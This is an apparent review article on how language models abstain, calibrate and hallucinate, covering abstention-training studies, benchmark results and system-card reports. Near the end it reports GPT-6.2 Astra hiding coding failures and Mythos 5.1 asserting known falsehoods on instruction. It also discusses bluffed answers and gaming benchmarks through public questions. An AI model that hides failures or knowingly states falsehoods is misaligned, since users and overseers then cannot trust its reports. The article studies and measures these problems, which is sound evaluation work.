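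The selector had also been given many more graded answers than the filter. To check whether this explained its success, the researchers used the same 8,000 answers to readjust the filter's scores. Coverage and risk barely changed, so the selector must have learned something about the answers that was missing from the original model's own judgement.

The changes to reinforcement learning gave no consistent gain over other versions of the training. Larger groups, practice at several thresholds and a reward that followed the stated threshold each raised the average score on TriviaQA slightly, but every difference could have been due to chance, and its sign varied between random starts. All four versions, however, scored far better than the original model when it was only given a threshold in its prompt. None beat the simple filter on TriviaQA, though version C did slightly better than the filter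 on Natural Questions. In an earlier round with other questions, models trained with a penalty for errors also scored better than models rewarded only for right answers.

Reinforcement learning might still work better with a different setup. Each run used only 504 questions, and the threshold had no effect on the update when every reply to a question was an answer. The automatic grading was also too strict because it required answers to match a reference list. A partial human review of 150 replies found 40 correct ones that the grading had marked as errors. Correcting these barely changed the selector's advantage on TriviaQA.

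### Abstention without training the model to abstain

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, go further and ask whether abstention training teaches abstention at all. A model may produce a smaller share of errors because it answers better or because it chooses better what to withhold. They separate the two with a formula for selective risk:

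risk = *E* / *c* − *A* − *D* × (1 − *c*) / *c*

Here *E* is the original model's error rate and *c* is coverage. *A* is the net share of answered questions that training turned from wrong to right. *D* is the share of unanswered questions that the original model would have got wrong.

In one case, training with TruthRL's three-way reward produced a model that answered 72.7% of TriviaQA questions and withheld the rest. The original model had been wrong on 39.8% of all the questions, which equals 54.7% of the number the trained model answered. On that same scale, training corrected a net 6.1%, and withholding removed another 32.4%, because the original model would have been wrong on 86.2% of the withheld questions. The trained model's risk, meaning the share of its answers that were wrong, was therefore 54.7 − 6.1 − 32.4 = 16.2%. The researchers then put a filter on the original model and adjusted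 it to the same coverage. The filter couldn't correct any answers, but 86.8% of those it withheld were wrong, so its risk was 54.7 − 32.6 = 22.1%. The trained model was more reliable only because training had corrected some answers, since the filter was slightly better at withholding wrong ones.

The same pattern held on average across three models and three sets of factual questions. Of the questions that the models declined to answer after TruthRL training, the original models would have got 84.3% wrong. The figure was only 59.5% for questions withheld by a filter based on the probability of the words in each answer. It was 84.6% for a filter called semantic entropy, which asks the model the same question ten more times and measures how much the meanings of its answers vary.

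These results suggested a simpler method, called TAPS. It trains the model only to give right answers, using the two-way reward that suppresses abstention, and then adds a filter. The best filter was a probe, a small statistical model that predicts from the answering model's internal activity whether an answer is right. The table compares average selective risk when each filtered model answers as many questions as the abstention-trained model beside it.

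| Abstention training | Risk after training | Original model with probe | TAPS with probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than a filter on a model with no extra training. TruthRL did better than that filter, but TAPS matched TruthRL. Across three settings of TruthRL's reward, TAPS had lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons, by an average of 1.5 points. That advantage came entirely from Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons before answering. On the other two models, TAPS was slightly worse on average.

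Training for accuracy sometimes weakened the signals the filters rely on, particularly in Llama 3.1 8B. Damani and colleagues similarly found that rewarding only right answers worsened calibration. The probe held up best because the researchers refitted it after training. It needs graded answers, while semantic entropy needs no grading but requires the model to answer each question many times.

Both October 2026 studies therefore support using a separate judge of answers, but for different reasons. Terven and colleagues improved the judge without changing the answers, whereas Zhang, Wang and colleagues got most of their improvement from better answers. Their reinforcement learning also used more data, with 5,000 to 10,000 training questions for each set.

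### New subjects and new thresholds

Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained and tested each model on questions from the same set, so their results don't show whether the filter works on unfamiliar subjects. Other experiments suggest that how well abstention training carries over to new subjects depends on the method. Wei and colleagues trained models on CRAG's factual questions, then tested them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model trained with the three-way reward got 84.6% right and abstained on 2.7%, compared with 83.0% and 0.7% before training. The model trained with their version of R-Tuning got 2.4% right and abstained on 91.3%.

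Some of that abstention may have been justified, because ordinary fine-tuning on the same factual questions reduced correct answers in mathematics to 16.3%. Fine-tuning seems to have made the model worse at solving the problems, and R-Tuning also trained it to decline them.

Discrimination seems to carry over to new subjects better than calibration does. When Damani and colleagues moved from HotpotQA to six other sets of questions, their model ranked right answers above wrong ones almost as well as before, but its calibration error grew from 3 points to 21. On Natural Questions, the selector of Terven and colleagues also still ranked answers better than the original model's judgement did, putting the right answer first in 79% of pairs compared with 65%. But only 54% of the answers it gave more than a 65% chance of being right were right, and only 66% of those it gave more than an 85% chance.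 It therefore showed too many answers and scored below a system that always abstains. After the grading errors found by the human review were corrected, its score was still slightly negative, though too close to zero to be sure it was below zero.

A developer could try to fix this by grading a few hundred answers in the new subject and recalculating the probabilities. The researchers did this for TriviaQA but did not test it on Natural Questions. A selector that ranked answers poorly in the new subject would still need retraining.

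Models trained to abstain respond weakly to new thresholds. In version C of the Qwen3-14B experiment, raising the stated threshold from 65% to 85% reduced coverage on TriviaQA by only 2 percentage points. Coverage fell by about as much in version D, whose reward had ignored the stated threshold. The same change roughly halved the separate selector's coverage.

Changing the reward for abstaining during training doesn't reliably control how often a model abstains. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained TruthRL models with different values of this reward. At −1, where abstaining is penalized as much as an error, the models answered nearly everything. At −0.9, coverage dropped sharply. That drop can be sensible, because this reward implies that a model should abstain when its chance of being right is below 5%, and it may have almost no chance on many factual questions. But raising the reward to 0,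 which raises the threshold to 50%, should have reduced coverage much further, and it made little difference. Adding a filter to one of these models can make it more cautious, but can't restore answers the model has learned not to give.

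## How released language models behave when they are unsure

AI companies seldom publish details of how they train their released models, so outsiders mostly have to judge the training by how the models answer questions. In September 2025, Kalai and colleagues compared two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, the set of 4,326 factual questions described earlier. One question asks for the years in which the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president. The selective risk is calculated from the published figures.

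| Reply | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" or similar | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Selective risk | 54% | 76% |

As in the later run described above, o4-mini, the older model, ranks higher on accuracy alone despite making many more errors. A penalty of only 0.05 points per error would reverse the ranking.

The newer model was still wrong on more than half of the questions it answered. If each correct answer earned one point and each error lost one, it would have scored −4 per 100 questions and o4-mini would have scored −51. A model that always said "I don't know" would have scored zero, higher than both.

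### What the cautious model held back

The two models may differ in what they know as well as in how readily they answer, so comparing the newer model with itself under different prompts helps show whether it makes good choices about when to answer. Kalai and colleagues later put the SimpleQA questions to both models in two ways. One prompt, whose results appeared earlier, gave only the question. The other added that only right answers earn credit, so the model should make its best guess if unsure.

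| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | Guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini | Guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

When both models had to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate than o4-mini. Its lower accuracy when guessing was optional therefore came from declining to answer, not from having less knowledge.

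The first two rows also show how well GPT-5-mini chose which answers to withhold. When told to guess, it answered about 62 more questions per 100 but got only about 6 more right. Fewer than one in ten of the withheld answers would therefore have been right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave without that instruction. If it had withheld the same number of answers at random, it would have given about 8 right answers per 100 questions, half the number it actually gave. GPT-5-mini therefore has some ability to distinguish questions it would answer correctly from those it would get wrong, though it still answers too often.

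Claude Opus 4.5 shows a similar but weaker pattern. It abstained on about a third of the plain questions, and its accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when it was told to guess. If it then answered nearly every question, roughly a quarter of the answers it had withheld would have been right, compared with 55% of those it gave without being told to guess. These comparisons are approximate because a model may answer the same question differently on a second run.

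### Telling a model what an error costs

An open rubric is a test question that includes the scoring rules for errors and abstentions. Kalai and colleagues used open rubrics to test four leading models in early 2026. They set penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points per error, but worded each penalty as the equivalent reward for abstaining.

They tested each model with and without the answer-twice check described earlier. When errors carried no penalty, the model picked the better of its two answers instead. The table gives average scores per question. The last two columns use the same one-point penalty, but the model was told about it only in the last.

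| Model | Check | Accuracy, rule unstated | Score at *L* = 1, rule unstated | Score at *L* = 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | No | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | No | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | No | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Grok 4 | Yes | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
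| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy but raised every model's score when errors lost points. Gemini 3 Pro's score, for instance, rose from 0.46 to 0.55 under a stated penalty.

Stating the rule also helped without the check. For GPT-5, stating the rule added 0.13 points and the check added 0.23, but together they added only 0.25, presumably because they prevent many of the same errors. The check helped GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro more than stating the rule did. For the other two models, stating the rule, which takes one sentence about scoring, worked about as well as the check, which takes two extra calls to the model.

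The check also improved scores at penalties of three and nine points, where all four models had scored below zero without it. But it isn't enough by itself when the stakes are high. When the models used the check without being told the scoring, only Gemini 3 Pro's answers would score clearly above zero under a three-point penalty. GPT-5 would roughly break even, and the other two would score below zero.

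Comparing a model's repeated answers to the same question exposes guessing when the guesses vary. When researchers asked a chatbot for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, it gave three different titles, all wrong, and comparing any two would have exposed the guessing. A model that gives the same wrong title every time passes this check, much as Koriat and Goldsmith's students confidently reported wrong answers to deceptive questions.

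Kalai and colleagues used each model's default settings and did not equalise costs, so the table isn't a fair ranking of the four companies. They also acknowledge a larger limitation, that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a chatbot something. A technician asking for a lift's weight limit, for example, doesn't specify a nine-point penalty for a wrong answer. A test closer to real use could leave the rule unstated and score answers by the harm an error would do. This would measure whether a model can identify the stakes without being told, but the researchers note that such harms are hard to quantify.

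A company that builds a product on a model could state the threshold in the instructions the model receives before each conversation. Judging by these results, the model would then abstain more often, but still not often enough.

Another option is to ask the model for its confidence. Humanity's Last Exam, the set of expert questions mentioned earlier, reports calibration error alongside accuracy, and in mid-2025 this error exceeded 70% for most models. Kalai and colleagues argue that calibration error is a poor measure of hallucination. If two models always report 0% confidence, one that is always wrong has zero calibration error, while one that is always right has the worst possible error. A user who ignores the confidence figures would be much better off with the second model.

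### AA-Omniscience and the models of late 2026

The models in these experiments are now old. More recent results come from AA-Omniscience (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. The test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and the natural sciences and mathematics.

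Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks models on three measures. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly. The net score, on a scale from −100 to 100, adds one point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer (an error penalty of one) and gives zero for abstaining. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly, whereas selective risk is the share of wrong answers among the questions it did answer.

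In late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had both the highest accuracy (79%) and the highest net score (67). The difference between the two figures is the share of questions it got wrong, about 12%. The next table shows the same calculation for two earlier models, using figures that Artificial Analysis published when GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model and after GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026. "Neither" covers abstentions and partly right answers.

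| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Hallucination rate | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 39% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 13% |

From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, selective risk fell by half while coverage stayed at about 91%, so greater caution can't explain the drop. The newer model was more reliable mainly because it got more answers right, which also explained part of the benefit in the training experiments. The actual gain may be larger, because in October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

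Fable 5.2 still gave a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it failed to get right, but this needn't reflect poor judgement. A perfectly calibrated model might be 90% sure of its answers to 90 questions and 10% sure of its answers to another 10. Under a one-point penalty for wrong answers, it should answer the first 90 and abstain on the rest. It would get 81 right and 9 wrong, so 9 of the 19 questions it failed to get right would be errors. That is a hallucination rate of 47%, even though the model made the best possible decision on every question.

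A low hallucination rate can be equally misleading. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate on the September ranking, at 1%. A model that declines every question has a rate of zero, and declining almost everything is a good policy for a model that knows very little. In their online summary, Kalai and colleagues explain that a small model that knows no Māori can say so when asked a question in Māori, whereas one that knows some has to work out how far to trust its answer.

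By November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rate, at 4%. Unlike the tiny models, it is one of the strongest available. But its net score was not among the top three, the lowest of which was 64. Since it made so few errors, its accuracy can't have been above about 66%, so it left about a third or more of the questions without a full answer.

Whether it is better to decline more questions, as Gemini does, or to answer more, as Fable does, depends on the penalty for wrong answers. If Gemini 4 Carbon got 60% of the questions right, a hallucination rate of 4% would mean that it answered 4% of the remaining 40% incorrectly, or 1.6% of all questions.

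| Model | *L* = 1 | *L* = 3 | *L* = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 67 | 43 | −29 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, if 60% right | 58 | 55 | 46 |

With a penalty of three points, the cautious model would come first, and with a penalty of nine, Fable 5.2 would score lower than if it had never answered. This assumes that the models would behave the same way under every penalty. Fable 5.2 might abstain more if told that errors carried a high penalty, as the older models did.

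Rankings by accuracy and by net score have often differed. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of its time but a net score of 20, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 33 and Claude Opus 4.7 with 26. In September, GPT-6 Astra was less accurate than Fable 5.1 but beat it by one point on net score, so it must have made fewer errors. GPT-6.2 Astra, the newer flagship OpenAI released in November, is not in the top three on any of the three measures.

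Developers could train a model on the published questions and so raise its score without making it more reliable. Artificial Analysis checked for this by comparing models' net scores on the public questions with their net scores on questions it keeps secret. Across 86 models, the averages differed by 0.2 points, which suggests that the public questions had not given models much of an advantage.

Kalai and colleagues complained in 2026 that tests of hallucination rarely make it onto the main leaderboards. That has changed somewhat since their survey. AA-Omniscience is now one of nine tests in the main index that Artificial Analysis uses to rank models, according to the company's *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. A developer who wants a high place in that index loses something by releasing a model that bluffs, though the loss is limited because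 the penalty is only one point and the other eight tests measure different abilities.

### Refusals and substitute models

The label "Default Fallback" on the Fable scores refers to how some models decline certain questions for safety reasons and pass them to a different model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that when Artificial Analysis tested the earlier Claude Fable 5, about 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly science questions, went to Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis counted Opus 4.8's answers, so the published scores combined the results of two models.

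Another testing company, Vals AI, published two sets of scores for Fable 5, one that included the substitute's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. It found that the model refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity. Such refusals don't show whether the model could have answered correctly. If a test counts them as abstentions, a model with strict safety rules may appear to be good at recognizing its limits. If the test includes a substitute's answers, the score partly reflects the substitute's ability to do this.

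### Does more reasoning help?

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers train this ability by rewarding right answers to difficult problems. Shi and colleagues found that rewarding small models only for right answers to mathematics problems made them abstain less often when a question had no answer, which gave reason to worry about such training.

On SimpleQA, o4-mini abstained on 1% of questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini on 52%, though both are OpenAI models that reason before answering. Other choices by the developer can therefore outweigh whatever effect reasoning has on abstention.

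Reasoning for longer helped Fable 5.2 recall or work out a few more answers but didn't make it noticeably more willing to abstain. Artificial Analysis lists the model at three levels of effort. From the lowest to the highest, accuracy rose from 77% to 79% and the net score from 64 to 67. Wrong answers fell only from about 13% to 12% of questions, and the share of questions without a full answer stayed at 9 or 10%. All three levels are high, so this comparison can't show how the model would behave without reasoning.

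### What developers report in system cards

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a long document describing the company's tests of the model. System cards often cover questions that simple factual tests leave out. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online guide to the card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, describes separate tests for errors about facts and errors about the input the model has received. The card also describes tests of whether the model resists false premises, such as a question about an event that never happened, and whether it changes a correct answer when a user presses it to. According to the guide, Mythos Preview did better than any earlier Claude model on nearly every measure of honesty.

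Later models did not improve steadily. In a June 2026 card, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinated markedly less than Sonnet 4.6. But in September, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it had to answer from memory. Mythos 5.1 gave more right answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower.

If the two models had about the same knowledge, the extra answers were right slightly less than half the time. When an error loses one point, the gains and losses nearly cancel. When an error loses three points, each extra right answer paired with an extra wrong one would lose two points overall. The new version seems to have become more likely to answer without becoming better at choosing which questions to answer, and reporting only its accuracy would make this look like progress.

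The same card reports that Mythos 5.1 was more likely than other recent Claude models to follow instructions to assert something it knew to be false, if it judged the falsehood to be fairly harmless. Better knowledge of its limits would not fix this, because the model makes these false statements out of obedience rather than ignorance.

OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra show that a published hallucination rate can change within hours. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of the launch announcement from 3 September. Early that afternoon, the page listed a rate of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. By 5:20 p.m. the figures were 2% and 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of how the available models perform, and it kept changing the rate afterwards. Both versions show a large improvement, but Astra's rate was about a third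 of Sol's in the first and about a fifth in the second.

These percentages can't be compared with the rates from AA-Omniscience, which have a different denominator and come from questions chosen to be hard. Results also depend on which cases are tested. The section on hallucinations in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers performance in cases that users had flagged. These cases come from real use, which is an advantage over trivia questions, but users flag only what they notice, so the cases are unlikely to include confident errors that nobody thinks to check, which may do the most harm.

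Early reports on GPT-6.2 Astra from outside OpenAI were less favourable. In *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark (极客公园) contrasted the model's excellent benchmark results with complaints from developers, who found it erratic and more prone to hallucination. These were impressions from the first hours after release, so they are weak evidence of how often the model is wrong. They suggest that a model can rise in the overall rankings while its users see no gain in reliability.

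### Searching, and tasks that take hours

SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience consist of short questions with one right answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that some models now score close to 100% on simple tests like SimpleQA, which leaves those models almost no questions to abstain on. In real use, a question may be ambiguous, or its answer may not be available anywhere.

A model that can search the web can look up a weight limit or a birthday instead of answering from memory or saying "I don't know." Doubt is then useful mainly as a reason to search. A test that forbids searching can't show whether the model searches when it should, or what it says when a search fails. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra includes a test with a broken search tool, where the honest reply is that the search did not work. The card lists this test under deceptive interactions with users, separately from hallucinations,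 so someone who looked only at the hallucination rate would miss it.

In long tasks, one reply may contain dozens of claims. If a report makes 50 independent claims and each has a 98% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 36%. The model needs to mark or leave out the few claims it is least sure of, rather than refuse to write the report. A test that sorts whole replies into right, wrong and abstained can't give credit for that.

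Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, a test of legal work that Artificial Analysis runs with the legal AI company Harvey, gives models 120 tasks from 24 areas of legal practice. Three judges grade each document against a list of criteria and check it against the task's source files. A document that meets every criterion but contains a material hallucination gets no credit. This rule gives a model a strong reason to leave a doubtful citation out of an otherwise good document, but no such reason when the document would fail anyway, because the score can't fall below zero. The difference between an incomplete document and one that cites an invented case might still matter a lot to a lawyer who relied on it.

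In research, an overconfident model may misjudge how good an idea is rather than whether a fact is true. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which experts used Claude Mythos 5.2, the version of Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards, on difficult scientific problems. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without it. But the model cited literature that was only superficially relevant and overestimated the novelty of a small variation on existing work. Anthropic concluded that it was "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" and also about which technical details mattered. Such judgements have no answer key, so neither a penalty for wrong answers nor a hallucination rate would reveal the fault.

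In programming, the equivalent of saying "I don't know" is admitting that part of the work failed. Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, relays a report by The New Stack that GPT-6.2 Astra was twice as likely to hide coding failures in OpenAI's own tests. Owen notes that the headline figure omits which model OpenAI compared it with, and a doubling means little without the original rate. Hiding a failure also differs from overconfidence, because the model may have had the evidence that its program didn't work, so better calibration would not correct it. Owen advises users to run the tests themselves and read the changes before accepting them, rather than rely on the model's statement that the work is done.
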